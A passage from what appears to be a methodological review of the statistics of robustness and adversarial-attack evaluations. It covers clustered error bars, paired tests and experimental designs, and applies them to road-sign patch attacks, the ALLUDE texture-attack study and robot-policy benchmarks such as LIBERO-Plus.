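Sometimes the number of samples is fixed, as when a benchmark has a limited set of scenes, and extra trials can only repeat existing samples. Miller considers a case where question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question K times multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3, which is the formula above with ρ = 1/3. Asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. In a comparison of two models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the study can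 reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using the same number of trials on 1,980 questions, with one answer each, would lower it to 4.2 points.

All of this applies to average success. A study of any-success or of the range of conditions needs many configurations per sample, however much compute they require.

### Comparing configurations or models on the same samples

Correlation between the outcomes of different configurations on the same sample makes their average less precise but helps when comparing them. If a study tests two configurations on the same n samples, the difference between their success rates has a variance of about 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, compared with 2σ²/n for separate sets of samples. The variance is lower because a sample that is easy to attack raises both rates, so its effect cancels in the difference.

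Suppose half of the configurations in the first table's 100 × 100 sweep put the patch on the upper part of the sign and half on the lower part. The overall success rate has a standard error of 2.8 points, but the difference between upper and lower has a standard error of only 0.84. In the single-configuration test, with 5,000 images for each position, the standard error of this difference is 1.0. The sweep's standard error is therefore nearly six times as large for the overall rate, but slightly smaller for the difference. This calculation assumes that position matters equally on every sign. If the effect varies between signs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the sweep's standard error for the difference rises to about 2.2 points, and the sweep is no longer more precise. A sweep compares configurations precisely on the samples it contains, but it still needs many samples for the result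 to hold on others.

The same reasoning applies to comparing two models. Robot control offers good data for this because one benchmark has become a common test in the field. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, in seven ways: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. It tests robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) on the original tasks, but in only 59.7% with a changed camera viewpoint and 37.2% with a changed starting pose.

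When one policy fails a task, others tend to fail it too. Fei and colleagues sorted the altered tasks into five levels by how many of four policies had solved them. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested a new, much smaller policy. Among tasks with a changed starting pose in one part of the benchmark, the new policy solved 94% of those that all four older policies had solved and 7% of those that none had. Comparing policies without regard to which tasks each one solved loses this information.

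When each model has one yes-or-no outcome per sample, McNemar's test makes the paired comparison. It sets aside the samples on which both models succeed or both fail. If the models are equally good, each remaining sample is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b samples solved only by the first model and c solved only by the second, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c),

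and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For small counts, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed for this test. The study trained pairs of robot policies that differed in one part of the training objective and ran each policy once on the same 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus. In one pair, the baseline learned to generate a picture of the near future, while the new version, JAM, learned to predict a compressed description of it. Of the roughly 240 tasks with a changed camera, JAM alone solved 71 and the baseline alone solved 9. McNemar's statistic is 62²/80 = 48, a value that would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion comparisons. In a second pair, built on a different pretrained model, the counts were 31 and 28. The statistic is then 3²/59 = 0.15, so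 the camera tasks provide no evidence of a difference between those two policies.

The test's power depends on how often the models disagree. Out of 1,000 samples, suppose one model solves 30 more than another. If they disagree on 100 samples, the split is 65 to 35, the statistic is 9 and the difference is clearly significant. If they disagree on 400, the split is 215 to 185, the statistic is 2.25 and the same lead of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

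McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. The 240 camera tasks are variants of 40 original ones, about six each, and JAM may win several variants of a task for the same reason. In the worst case, all six variants of a task always have the same outcome, and the design effect is 6. Dividing the test statistic of 48 by 6 gives 8, with a p-value of about 0.005, so this difference would still be significant, though smaller ones often would not be.

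### LIBERO-Plus: 10,030 tasks or 40?

Fei and colleagues criticise earlier robot benchmarks because many had fewer than 100 test scenarios. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, has 10,030, and a policy normally attempts each one once. All the scenarios come from the 40 tasks of an older benchmark, LIBERO. For someone who wants to know how a policy will do on other tasks, LIBERO-Plus therefore has 40 samples with about 250 configurations each, rather than 10,030 samples with one configuration each.

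Success rates on LIBERO-Plus are measured on a deliberately difficult selection of configurations, not a random sample. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidates, ran several policies on them and removed those that all or most of the policies solved, so that scores would not bunch near 100%. They also balanced the types of alteration. The filtering seems to have had a moderate effect. OpenVLA-OFT's success rates fell in five of the seven categories between the first analysis and the final benchmark, by at most 5.3 points. The suite sizes are also uncertain. Fei and colleagues list 2,293 tasks in the Spatial suite, whereas Lee and colleagues count 2,402, although their totals over all four suites match. Yu and colleagues drew 15% of each suite, and their sample sizes agree with Lee and colleagues' counts.

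Lee and colleagues argue that one rollout per altered task is sufficient because each original task has about 250 variants. With about 2,500 rollouts per suite, they estimate a standard error below one percentage point. This calculation is correct for independent trials, but whether it is appropriate depends on what the score is meant to describe.

Statisticians call a factor fixed if the study includes all the levels that the claim is about, and random if the levels represent a larger population. The ten tasks are fixed if the claim is only about them. Differences between them are then part of the result, the design effect does not apply, and the error is below one point. If the claim is about tasks of this kind in general, the ten tasks are a sample, and a different ten would have produced a different score.

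With ρ = 0.1 and 250 variants per task, the design effect is 25.9, so the standard error is about five times as large as it would be if the variants were independent. At a success rate of 50%, it is 5 percentage points instead of 1. At the higher success rates that CoTinyVLA achieved, it is between 3 and 4 points.

| Suite | CoTinyVLA's success rate | Lead over the best older policy | Standard error, these ten tasks | Standard error, new tasks (ρ = 0.1) |
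|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.8% | 4.7 points | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Object | 87.3% | 2.8 points | 0.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Goal | 86.6% | 15.9 points | 0.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Long | 80.7% | 3.0 points | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |

The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption, since Lee and colleagues give no success rates for individual original tasks. It would mean that success rates across the ten tasks in a suite have a standard deviation of about 11 points around an average of 87%, which is not extreme. For Spatial, the standard error would be 1.1 points if ρ were 0.01 and 5.0 points if ρ were 0.3. At ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size of a suite cannot exceed 100, however many variants someone generates.

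The leads in the table are harder to judge. All the policies faced the same tasks, so a paired analysis would remove much of the variation between tasks. Lee and colleagues lacked the older policies' outcomes on individual tasks, so they could not pair the results and treated the scores as independent. If ρ is 0.1 for both policies and pairing removes none of that variation, only the lead of 15.9 points on Goal is clearly larger than its error. The other three leads may also hold for new tasks, but the published percentages are not enough to tell. Releasing a file of every outcome with a benchmark could settle such questions.

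Nobody drew LIBERO's tasks at random, so there is arguably no population to which an error bar could refer. Miller's framework has the same difficulty, and he calls the larger population of questions hypothetical. This limits what the wider error bar means, but it doesn't justify using the narrow one for general claims. A hand-picked set of ten tasks is usually a worse guide to other tasks than a random set would be, so the wider error bar is more likely too small than too large. Lee and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by limiting their conclusions to LIBERO-Plus.

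### Calculating honest error bars

A researcher doesn't need to know ρ to analyse a finished study, because the data reflect it. The simplest method is to compute one success rate per sample and treat these rates as the observations, as in the road-sign example. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, give nearly the same result and also work when samples have different numbers of trials. To compute the clustered standard error, the researcher sums the deviations of each sample's outcomes from the overall average, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the total number of trials.

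For the four road signs, the sums of deviations are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, so the clustered standard error is √14/24, or 15.6 points. The calculation from the four success rates gave 18. The clustered formula gives a lower figure because it omits the factor √(n/(n − 1)), which corrects for estimating the average from the same n samples. This correction doesn't matter with hundreds of samples. With few samples, a 95% interval also needs a multiplier larger than 1.96 standard errors. The multiplier is 2.26 for ten samples and 3.18 for four. Together, the two corrections widen the interval by 22% for ten samples. For the four road signs, the corrected interval extends 57 points to either side of 33%.

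The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles the routine cases. It calculates clustered standard errors and paired comparisons from a table of individual outcomes, and can read the output of common language-model test programs. According to its documentation, all of the methods are decades old.

A bootstrap, which resamples whole samples with all their trials, is more flexible. It draws n samples with replacement and recalculates the result, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, but it also works for quantities without a simple formula, such as the share of images on which a patch fools the model at more than half of the positions. The resampled unit has to match the claim. On LIBERO-Plus, an interval for new tasks requires resampling the 40 original tasks, each with all its variants,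 because resampling the 10,030 variants individually treats the original tasks as fixed.

Mixed models are useful when a study varies several things at once. A typical one for patches is

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁·(patch size) + β₂·(position) + uᵢ,

where the β terms are fixed effects and uᵢ is a random effect, an amount by which sample i is easier or harder to attack than average. The program estimates the β terms and the variance of uᵢ together, and it can cope with missing trials. Its usual assumption that uᵢ follows a bell curve fits attack data badly when many samples always fail or always survive. The coefficients also describe the effect of patch size on a given sample, so the researcher has to convert them before quoting a change in the average success rate.

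None of these methods can provide information about samples that the study did not include. With ten samples, a bootstrap produces intervals that are too narrow, and a mixed model may estimate the variance between samples as zero when it is large. It is better to report all ten success rates and use an exact test. If one model beats another on all ten samples, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. Nine out of ten gives 0.02, and eight out of ten gives 0.11. With five samples, the p-value is 0.06 even if one model wins on all five. Ten samples can therefore show that one model is consistently better, but they give only a rough estimate of how much better.

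### Random seeds as another level

A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training a model, such as the order of the data. Training again with another seed gives a slightly different model with a different score. Testing one trained model on more samples does not reduce this variation, so researchers need several training runs to support a claim about a training method, though not a claim about one released model.

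Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide one of the better measurements in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They trained a robot policy to choose the same movements when the camera shows the same scene from another angle, and compared it with a control trained on the same data without this objective. They trained each version with three seeds, and each trained policy attempted all 1,599 camera tasks in LIBERO-Plus three times.

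| Training seed | Control | New objective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 7.4 points |
| 43 | 80.7% | 87.6% | 6.9 points |
| 44 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 8.0 points |

Huang and colleagues used a paired bootstrap over the 1,599 tasks and got an interval of 6.5 to 8.3 points for the average gain. An interval calculated from only the three differences in the table, with the large multiplier that three observations require, is 6.1 to 8.8 points. The two intervals are similar and both are far above zero, so variation between seeds or individual tasks can't explain the gain. Neither interval accounts for how the gain might change with a different set of 40 original tasks.

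The standard deviation between the control's three runs is 0.8 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it well. By the usual formula, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5 points, which matters when one method leads another by a small margin. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above the best competitor, from a single trained model. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two equally good methods would differ by at least 2.1 points in about 6% of comparisons. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in Huang and colleagues' control on one type of camera change, the figure is 29%. Lee and colleagues also trained their final model with one seed, and they say variation between training runs is the one source of error they did not measure.

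Two models can score the same on clean inputs and still differ under perturbation. Yu and colleagues trained one version of JAM for 10,000 steps and another for 20,000. Both succeeded in 97.45% of rollouts on the unaltered tasks, but on LIBERO-Plus they scored 48.5% and 55.6% respectively. Because training length differed between the runs, this gap is not a measure of seed variance.

Attacks also have random seeds, whose effect on the results depends on how the study uses them. If every image gets its own random starting point, the seed is part of the configuration and its effect averages out over the images. But if a researcher optimises one patch and pastes it onto 10,000 images, all 10,000 trials depend on the same optimisation run. The result is then precise for that patch, but the study has only one sample of the method that produced it.

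## Choosing which configurations to run

A study that attacks each sample in several ways also has to choose which configurations to run, because even a few factors give more combinations than most budgets allow. Five factors with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations. Smaller designs run only some of them, and these designs differ in what they can show about interactions between factors.

The main effect of a factor is the change in success rate when that factor changes, averaged over the levels of all the others. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the invented example below, a patch on a road sign is small or large, the camera views it from the front or the side, and the test takes place by day or at night. The success rates show both main effects and interactions. The last two columns mark the cells that two of the smaller designs would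 run.

| Size | Viewpoint | Lighting | Success rate | One factor at a time | Half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Front | Day | 30% | yes | |
| Large | Front | Day | 50% | yes | yes |
| Small | Side | Day | 20% | yes | yes |
| Large | Side | Day | 40% | | |
| Small | Front | Night | 30% | yes | yes |
| Large | Front | Night | 10% | | |
| Small | Side | Night | 20% | | |
| Large | Side | Night | 0% | | yes |

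Enlarging the patch adds 20 points by day and subtracts 20 points at night, perhaps because a large glossy surface reflects the headlights. The main effect of size is therefore zero, although size matters in both kinds of lighting. The interaction between size and lighting is −20 points, half the difference between the size effect at night and by day.

### Five designs, from cheapest to most expensive

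The one-factor-at-a-time design starts from a baseline cell and changes each factor separately. If the baseline is a small patch seen from the front by day, the design needs four cells. The measured effects are +20 points for the large patch, −10 for the side view and 0 for night. Adding these effects predicts a rate of 50% for a large patch seen from the front at night, but the true rate is 10%. The design cannot reveal this error because it never changes two factors at once. With a night-time baseline, the measured effect of the large patch would have been −20 points.

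Changing one factor at a time also uses trials inefficiently. If a study splits 800 trials equally between the four cells, each effect is estimated by comparing 200 trials with 200. In a full factorial design, all 800 trials contribute to every main effect, so each comparison is 400 against 400 and has half the variance. With ten two-level factors, changing one at a time gives each estimate 5.5 times the variance of the full factorial design. Its advantages are that the number of cells grows slowly as factors are added and that each result refers to one easily described change.

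A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of the cells. A half fraction for the example codes large, side and night as +1 and their alternatives as −1, then keeps the cells whose three codes multiply to +1. Each level appears in two of the four remaining cells, and each pair of levels from different factors appears once. The main effects are as precise as in the full design with the same number of trials. However, each main effect now includes the interaction between the other two factors, a problem called aliasing. The half fraction gives an effect of −30 points for the side view, of which −10 comes from the viewpoint and −20 from the interaction between size and lighting.

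Larger fractions can avoid this. For five two-level factors, 16 of the 32 cells are enough to estimate all five main effects and all ten two-way interactions, if interactions between three or more factors are negligible.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a chosen number of runs evenly over the range of every factor. For eight runs, the researcher lists eight evenly spaced values of each factor, shuffles each list separately and reads across the lists. The method works best for continuous factors. Eight runs could cover eight viewing angles, eight patch sizes and eight light levels, whereas a full grid of these values would have 512 cells. It suits estimating the average success rate and broad trends in each factor, but the shuffle determines which combinations occur. With four runs of the road-sign example, seven out of nine shuffles would make at least two factors always change together,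 so nobody could separate their effects. The remaining shuffles would produce a half fraction.

A covering array contains every combination of levels for any t factors at least once. Pairwise arrays, with t = 2, are the most common, and software usually builds them by repeatedly adding the run that covers the most missing pairs. The half fraction is the smallest pairwise array for the road-sign example. With more factors, covering arrays need fewer runs than balanced fractions because they can include some pairs more often than others. For ten two-level factors, six runs can cover all 180 pairs of levels, compared with 12 for a balanced fraction and 1,024 for the full design.

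Software testers use covering arrays to find faults that only certain combinations trigger. A covering array can find such a combination but estimates its effect poorly. If an attack succeeds in one of the six runs, any of the 45 pairs of levels in that run could be responsible. The array can also miss conditions that require three particular levels. Unlike most software faults, attacks may work only some of the time. If the right combination succeeds on half of all samples, testing it on one sample misses it half the time, and testing it on five misses it about 3% of the time.

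A full factorial design runs all eight cells and can estimate the three main effects, the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction. PatchMap's grid of positions is a dense sweep of a single factor. A full design covers only the levels chosen for each factor, which may leave out conditions such as dusk, and the number of runs multiplies with every new factor.

| Effect on success rate | One factor at a time | Half fraction | Full factorial |
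|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Side view | −10 | −30 | −10 |
| Night | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Size × lighting | no estimate | no estimate | −20 |

### ALLUDE: 100 configurations out of 5,400

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, used Latin hypercube sampling to choose configurations for attacks on three-dimensional objects. Their system renders an object in a photorealistic game engine and alters its surface texture until a detector stops finding it. They sampled 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations of 4 optimisers, 10 object-scene pairs, 5 camera paths, 9 weather conditions and 3 detectors.

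The choice of design is understandable. Varying one factor at a time would take 27 cells but reveal no interactions, and a pairwise covering array would take 90. A balanced fraction, in which every pair of levels occurs equally often, would take at least 5,400 runs, because the number of runs must be a multiple of 10 × 5, 10 × 4, 9 × 3 and all the other pairwise products. If the study had used nine objects, nine weather conditions and three levels of everything else, a balanced fraction would have needed only 81 runs. A random shuffle of 100 runs would miss, on average, about 26 of the 90 combinations of object and weather.

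Phute and colleagues measured the detector's average precision for the object, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections. They counted an attack as successful if this score fell below 0.5. They excluded 14 of the 100 runs because the detector did not find the object even with its normal texture. Of the remaining 86 runs, the attack succeeded in 40 (46.5%) and lowered the score by at least 0.10 in 62.

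| Factor | Levels | Lowest and highest success rate | Loss of model fit without the factor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 10 | 0% (fire hydrant), 100% (traffic light) | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 5 | 20% (flyover), 78% (stationary, elevated) | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 9 | — | 4% | 0.84 |
| Optimiser | 4 | 41%, 57% | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | 3 | 38% (YOLOv11), 56% (Faster R-CNN) | under 1% | 0.75 |

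The exclusions were uneven across objects and camera paths. Six of the 14 unusable runs involved the bench, leaving only four usable runs for that object. If each camera path started with 20 runs, as a balanced sample implies, the published percentages and totals fit only one division of the usable runs: 9 for the stationary elevated camera, 17 for the stationary frontal camera and 20 for each of the three moving cameras. The highest success rate, 78% for the stationary elevated camera, would then be 7 out of 9, with a 95% interval from 40% to 97%. The detectors often missed the normal object from this camera, so their remaining detections may have been fragile too. Phute and colleagues conclude that success falls as the camera path becomes more complex, but the success rate was lower for the stationary frontal camera (41%) than for either camera that circled the object (65% and 45%).

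The effect of the object is convincing, but its cause is less clear. Each object appeared in only one scene, so differences between objects may partly reflect differences between scenes. The attack was also limited to the pedestrian's clothing and the stop sign's face, whereas it could change the whole surface of the other objects. Phute and colleagues suggest that large textured surfaces such as buses, traffic lights and stop signs are easy targets, but attacks on the stop sign succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs.

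The significance tests come from a logistic regression with 26 coefficients fitted to 86 outcomes, or about three outcomes per coefficient. Because there were so few, Phute and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which pulls all coefficients towards zero. Without it, the coefficient for traffic lights would be infinite because every attack on them succeeded. The researchers then compared the fit with and without each factor and took the p-value from a chi-squared distribution. That distribution is right for unpenalised models with many observations per coefficient, but this model has a penalty and few observations. The penalty tends to make the p-values too large and the small sample tends to make them too small, so it is hard to say whether they are too large or too small overall. A permutation test would not rely on the chi-squared distribution, because it shuffles a factor's levels among the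 runs thousands of times and recalculates the statistic each time.

A simpler check, a chi-squared test on the successes per object that ignores all other factors, supports the result for objects (χ² = 30.7, 9 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.0003). The same test for camera paths, using the division of runs worked out above, gives p ≈ 0.016. This would not be significant after a simple correction for testing five factors, so the camera result is suggestive at best.

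### What ALLUDE's null results mean

Phute and colleagues state in a heading that attack success "generalizes across optimizers and detectors", because neither factor had a statistically significant effect. Success ranged from 38% to 56% across the three detectors, with about 29 usable runs each. The standard error of this 18-point difference is √(0.38 × 0.62/29 + 0.56 × 0.44/29), or 12.9 points. If the true difference is 18 points, a test at the 5% level has only about 29% power. A joint test of all three detectors, like the one in the study, has about 21% power.

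The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +43 points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one. To detect a difference of 18 points with 80% power, the study would need about 117 usable runs per detector, or 351 in total. With 29 runs per detector, the smallest difference it could detect at that power is about 36 points. Phute and colleagues are more careful in the text below the heading than in the heading itself. They draw no conclusion from the order of the detectors and call for a dedicated experiment.

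Running the same 29 configurations on all three detectors would give such an experiment more power without extra runs. If the correlation between outcomes on the same configuration were 0.5, the standard error would fall to 9.1 points and the power would rise to about 50%. However, the study would cover fewer combinations of object, camera and weather.

The evidence on optimisers and weather is weaker still. The power to detect the 16-point gap between the best and worst optimiser is about 18%. The optimisers also used different amounts of computation, from 4 gradient calculations for FGSM to 80 for AutoAttack. Each weather condition had nine or ten usable runs, so the study was likely to detect only a difference of more than 60 points between two conditions. But Phute and colleagues write that attacks reached the same success rate in all nine weather conditions. They also optimised and tested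 each attack in the same weather, so their results provide little evidence about how a fixed texture performs when the weather changes.

The sample is far too small to estimate the two-way interactions. The five factors have 26 main-effect coefficients and 251 two-way interaction coefficients, and 86 outcomes cannot determine all 277. Phute and colleagues acknowledge that estimating interactions would need more runs. But interactions also affect the main-effect estimates they report, because an incomplete sample partly mixes the two, as the half fraction does in the road-sign example.

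A second experiment in the study tests fixed textures on a car, first in nine weather conditions with one stationary camera and then on five camera paths at noon in clear weather. This one-factor-at-a-time design covers 13 of the 45 possible combinations. The texture that Phute and colleagues optimised reduced the detection score to 0.00 in all nine weather conditions, a result they call weather-invariant, but the score averaged 0.71 on the other four camera paths. Because they varied the camera path only at noon in clear weather, the experiment provides no evidence about moving cameras in rain or fog.

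In the controls, the effect of texture depended on lighting. The car's normal paint scored 1.00 both at noon and at night, while a random-noise texture scored 1.00 at noon but 0.00 at night. Success at night is therefore poor evidence that a texture was well optimised.

### Combined perturbations in robot-policy tests

Simulated robot tasks provide better data on interactions because researchers can repeat the same task under many conditions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven robot policies with 22 perturbations, one at a time. They ran each perturbation at three severities on the 40 LIBERO tasks with five random seeds, or 13,200 perturbed rollouts per policy. Success rates fell from 79–97% without perturbations to 40–63% with them.

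This design cannot show how perturbations combine. Testing all 231 pairs would take 46,200 rollouts per policy at a single severity and 415,800 at every combination of severities. But Chen and colleagues ran every perturbation on every policy, so they can estimate interactions between perturbation and policy, meaning how much a perturbation's effect depends on the policy. With irrelevant clauses added to the instruction, policies kept on average 48.5% of their normal success rate. OpenVLA-OFT was slightly less robust than average overall, so main effects alone would predict that it keeps about 43%, but it kept 0.4%. Under motion blur, the share ranged from 2.3% for UniVLA to 68.6% for the best policy. Interactions of this size would make a single ranking of perturbations or policies misleading.

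The timing of a perturbation can matter as much as its type. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) compares changes made before a rollout with similar changes made during it. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the receiving object was moved before the rollout and 29.2% when it was moved during the rollout. When the camera was changed instead, it succeeded 6.3% of the time with the change made before the rollout and 60.8% with the change made during it. The evaluation used only eight tasks, and the paired changes may differ in strength, but such large gaps in opposite directions suggest that the effect of timing depends on the type of perturbation.

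Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, perturbed the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the images, the robot's movements and the wording of the instruction, first separately and then all together. They chose ten starting states for each of 40 tasks and used the same perturbation values for each state in the separate and combined tests. Running seven conditions (six separate and one combined) on 400 states at three severities took 8,400 rollouts per policy. Another 2,000 unperturbed rollouts brought the total to 10,400 for each of the six main policies.

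Pairing the tests this way makes it possible to follow individual states. Some states passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one. Sawada and Kasahara call these emergent failures. Other states failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. The last column below is the combined success rate minus the share of states that passed all six separate tests, and its intervals come from resampling whole tasks.

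| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Failed separately, passed combined | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | +0.25 (−6.0 to +6.5) |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | −4.0 (−10.0 to +2.3) |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | −7.0 (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | −11.0 (−19.5 to −2.8) |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the two kinds of change cancel almost exactly, although they affect more than a quarter of the states. Across all six policies and three severities, the interval for the difference excluded zero in 10 of 18 cases. For SmolVLA at medium severity, the combined perturbations did less harm than the separate tests suggested, with a difference of +5.5 points, but this was no longer significant when Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests with another random seed. The difference for π0.5 also shrank, from −7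 to −3 points, while the larger negative differences for VLA-JEPA at medium and high severity persisted.

Random variation may account for some of the changed outcomes. Suppose that every test, separate or combined, succeeds independently with probability 0.95, so that combining perturbations has no effect. A state then passes all six separate tests with probability 0.95⁶, or 74%, and the outcome changes for 29% of states. Most of these states fail at least one separate test and pass the combined test, because they have six chances to fail separately and only one to fail combined. This model cannot produce emergent-failure rates of 13% or more, but states with less certain outcomes could.

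Sawada and Kasahara argue that randomness is not the explanation because both rates changed by less than three points in the repeat, but pure noise would also give stable rates. Repeating each condition and counting how many individual states change their outcome would be more informative. The concern is smaller for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which do not choose their actions at random.

Whether a combination does more damage than expected also depends on how the researcher calculates the expected success rate. Sawada and Kasahara's independence prediction multiplies the six separate success rates. For OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds in 96.7% of unperturbed rollouts, six harmless perturbations would give a prediction of 0.967⁶, or 82%, because the formula counts the ordinary failures six times. A fairer prediction multiplies the shares of normal performance that remain:

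expected success = s₀ × (s₁/s₀) × (s₂/s₀) × … × (s₆/s₀),

where s₀ is the unperturbed success rate and s₁ to s₆ are the rates under each perturbation alone. For OpenVLA-OFT this is 18% higher than the simple product. In five of the six policies, the share of states that passed all six separate tests was above the simple product at every severity. Some of that surplus probably comes from counting ordinary failures repeatedly.

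An earlier test by Fei and colleagues avoids this problem. They applied six kinds of perturbation to OpenVLA-OFT, singly and in pairs, with 2,000 rollouts per condition. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

Δ = (s₀·s₁₂ − s₁·s₂)/(s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂)²,

where s₁₂ is the success rate under both perturbations. It is negative exactly when s₁₂ is below s₁·s₂/s₀, the two-factor version of the fairer prediction. Fei and colleagues report negative values throughout, so these pairs did more damage than the single results imply. The size of Δ is hard to interpret. With the single success rates for changed cameras and starting poses given earlier (59.7% and 37.2%), the expected rate for the pair is 22.9%. If the actual rate were 18%, Δ would be only −0.01.

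Neither study supports a general formula for calculating combined robustness from single tests. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of perturbations did extra damage to one policy, while Sawada and Kasahara found that the direction and size of the effect depend on the policy and the severity. A claim about combined conditions therefore requires testing them directly. If a study has already run the six separate tests on the same states, adding one combined condition increases the number of perturbed rollouts by only a sixth. Showing which perturbations interact would take a fractional or full factorial design rather than a single combined condition.

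### Sweeping and searching

The five designs above are all sweeps, in which the researcher chooses the configurations before seeing any outcomes. Sweeps suit questions about average success or the range of conditions. A search instead uses earlier outcomes to choose the next configuration, usually to find the most damaging one, so it is better for questions about the worst case.

In the road-sign example, a simple search could start with the small patch seen from the front by day, try one change at a time and keep any improvement. It would switch to the large patch, then try the side view and night, and stop at 50%, the highest rate in the table. If it started with the small patch seen from the front at night, it would stop at 30%, because a larger patch helps only by day and no other single change improves the rate. Interactions can therefore stop a search before it finds the highest rate,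 as well as distort a low-compute sweep, so running the search from several starting configurations can help.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, combined a sweep with a search. They first tested 268 perturbation settings one at a time on 18 scenarios with two reference policies. For each type of perturbation, they kept the settings that did the most damage or best separated the two policies. They next tested 7 combinations of perturbation categories and 15 combinations of individual factors. For each number of categories (one, two or three), they chose the combination that most damaged both reference policies. They then ran the three chosen combinations on 270 scenarios with 12 policies, with 50 rollouts each.

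The R-Score, the percentage of unperturbed performance that a policy retains, averaged 16.5 with two perturbation factors, 8.5 with four and 2.9 with eight. This decline may not be due to the number of factors alone, because the combinations are not nested. Only random errors in the robot's movements appear in all three, and a changed starting pose, one of the most harmful perturbations in the first stage, appears only in the combination of two. Xiao and colleagues also give no prediction from single perturbations on the same policies and scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether the combined damage exceeded what the separate effects would imply.

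Xiao and colleagues call the three combinations representative, but they chose them for how much they lowered performance and discarded any that reduced both reference policies to zero. The average over the three, 9.3, therefore estimates neither typical nor worst-case performance under combined perturbations. The selection also affects comparisons between policies, because the researchers searched for weaknesses in only two of the twelve and tested the other ten on the same combinations.

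The same problem arises whenever a study averages the points a search visited. The eight cells in the road-sign table have an average success rate of 25%. The search that began by day visited cells with rates of 30%, 50%, 40% and 10%, which average 32.5%. A longer search would spend more of its trials near the best cell and push the average closer to 50%. The average therefore depends on how long the search ran and how well it worked, and no longer corresponds to any set of conditions a camera might meet.

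Researchers can correct for this if the search picked configurations at random and each had a known, nonzero probability of being picked. They then weight each outcome by the configuration's probability in actual use, divided by the probability that the search would pick it. A search that always moves to the best-looking neighbour gives most configurations a probability of zero, and no weighting can recover their success rates. Researchers can more simply set aside part of the budget for a random sample or a balanced sweep, report the average from those trials alone, and start the search from the most vulnerable cells.

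Searches are still useful for finding weaknesses to fix. Xiao and colleagues trained the policy π0.5 on difficult scenarios with variations of the four-factor combination. Its robustness score under that combination rose by 31.8 points on scenarios held out from training, compared with 10.9 points after training on LIBERO-Plus's single perturbations. The comparison favours their method because the training data resembled the test condition, but the gain shows that training could reduce the weakness the search had found.

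The configuration that a search selects also needs a test on new images, since luck plays a part in its selection. If eight configurations all have a true success rate of 25% and a study tries each on a separate set of 20 images, the highest observed rate will be about 39% on average.

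## What confidence a result supports when many attack variants were tried

If an attack never succeeds, the measured success rate is 0% and the usual standard error is zero too. It is more useful to ask which true rates would make such a clean result unlikely. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

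(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an attack fails in all n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate at about 3/n. For 100 trials this gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. The same reasoning gives a lower bound for an attack that never fails. The abstract stickers of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in all 15 photographs, so the lower bound on their success rate is 0.05^(1/15), or 82%, if we treat the 15 viewpoints as random draws.

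### 10,000 failed trials on 100 samples

The n in this formula counts independent trials. Suppose a study attacks 100 randomly chosen images with the same 100 configurations and every attack fails. Attacks on the same image are not independent, so n is 100, and the bound on the share of images vulnerable to at least one of these configurations is 3/100, or 3%. Setting n to 10,000, the total number of attacks, would wrongly give a bound of 0.03%.

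The average success rate has the same bound of 3%, because all 100 configurations might succeed on every vulnerable image. Only an assumption about the correlation between trials could lower that bound.

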